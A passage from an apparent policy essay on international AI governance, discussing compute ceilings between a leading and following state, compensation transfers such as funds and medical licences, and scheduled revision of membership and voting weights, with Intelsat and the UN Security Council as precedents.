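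Between countries, a common ceiling also slowly removes the lead, because the leader stops when it reaches the ceiling and the follower keeps going until it gets there too. China would welcome that, and the United States would see itself as the declining state A. A ceiling that rises in steps, as safety work reaches each milestone, would let the leader move on sooner if it had done the work. That is fair only if the follower accepts whoever judges the milestones.

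### Sharing the leader's gains

The worked case fails because of a shortfall of 10 in the second period, so a transfer of that size would save it. A can't rely on B's promise, but B could give A something in the first period that A can keep. That asset has to hold its value after the handover. Models and rented access have the same weakness here as they do as club goods. Data centres on the follower's soil last longer, but like any sale of chips, they increase the follower's power, which may in turn frighten the leader.

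Benefits with little military use make better compensation. The leader could pay in advance into a fund managed by a third party, or license medical discoveries permanently instead of year by year. These benefits could satisfy a state that mainly fears poverty, but they would not satisfy one that fears domination. A government that, unlike the satisfied powers of 1815, wants to overturn the existing order might accept them and continue racing.

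A public law in the leading country would make the transfer somewhat more reliable than a president's promise would, because a successor would have to persuade the legislature to repeal it. Because the Communist Party controls China's legislature, foreigners would not trust an equivalent Chinese law, and China would have to offer more in advance.

### Revising membership and votes

Members can also agree from the start to revise membership and voting weights later, as Intelsat's founders did when they scheduled a renegotiation. Without such a rule, a group keeps the balance of power from the year it was founded. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil have campaigned for permanent seats on the UN Security Council for over twenty years without success.

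Scheduled revision mainly prevents a revolt by rising members. A state whose chips and models had become important could wait for the next review instead of founding a rival group. Revision helps a declining state much less, because its rivals gain through the review what they would otherwise have gained through pressure. In the worked case, a rule that gave B more votes in the second period would not change A's position, and a rule more generous to B would make A fight sooner.

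Revision therefore has to leave every member with minimum rights that no review can reduce, such as the right to be consulted, to receive warnings and to buy certain goods on the same terms as other members. These rights work only if a state that has fallen behind can still enforce them. For example, other members could jointly hold part of the supply chain, so that the leader would lose chipmaking equipment if it cut anyone off.

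Reviews would also have to be much more frequent than Intelsat's. A seat formula based on published test scores would encourage members to train models for the tests, and one based on chip numbers would encourage them to hoard chips. Annual reviews that combined several measures would be harder to manipulate, though each would reopen the argument about rank. An agreement renewed every year would commit members for less time, and a state that had suddenly pulled ahead could leave at the next renewal without violating it.
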